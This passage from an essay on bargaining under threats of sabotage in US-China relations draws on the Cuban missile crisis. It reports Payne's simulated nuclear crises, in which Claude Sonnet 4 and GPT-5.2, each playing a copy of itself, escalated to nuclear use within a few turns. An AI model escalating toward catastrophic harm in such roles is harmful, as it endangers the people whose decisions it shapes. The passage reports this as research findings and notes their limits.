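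Leaders find it difficult to reach a deal when one side has threatened to attack. Wildeford and Delaney warn that negotiating with China under the threat of sabotage could look like giving in to blackmail, which might prevent an American president from accepting a settlement in the country's interest. Pauly adds that a government can become so committed to a threat that it ignores a concession when it comes. Opportunities to bargain often appear just before the threatened attack, as they did with Iraq in 2002.

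A reputation for carrying out threats can speed up a crisis. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 each played against a copy of itself. The two Claudes had the highest mutual credibility of any pairing, but they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. The GPT-5.2 game reached nuclear use on turn six and lasted 40 turns. Each side believed the other's threats and escalated anyway, which Payne calls a "credibility trap". Credible threats on both sides therefore don't guarantee restraint, though two pairings of outdated models can't show how often governments would escalate in this way.

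The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended when both sides compromised. President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. His officials denied the missile trade for 25 years, and many people learned the story as a contest of nerve that the Soviets lost. A leader who believed that version might refuse a compromise that Kennedy himself had accepted.
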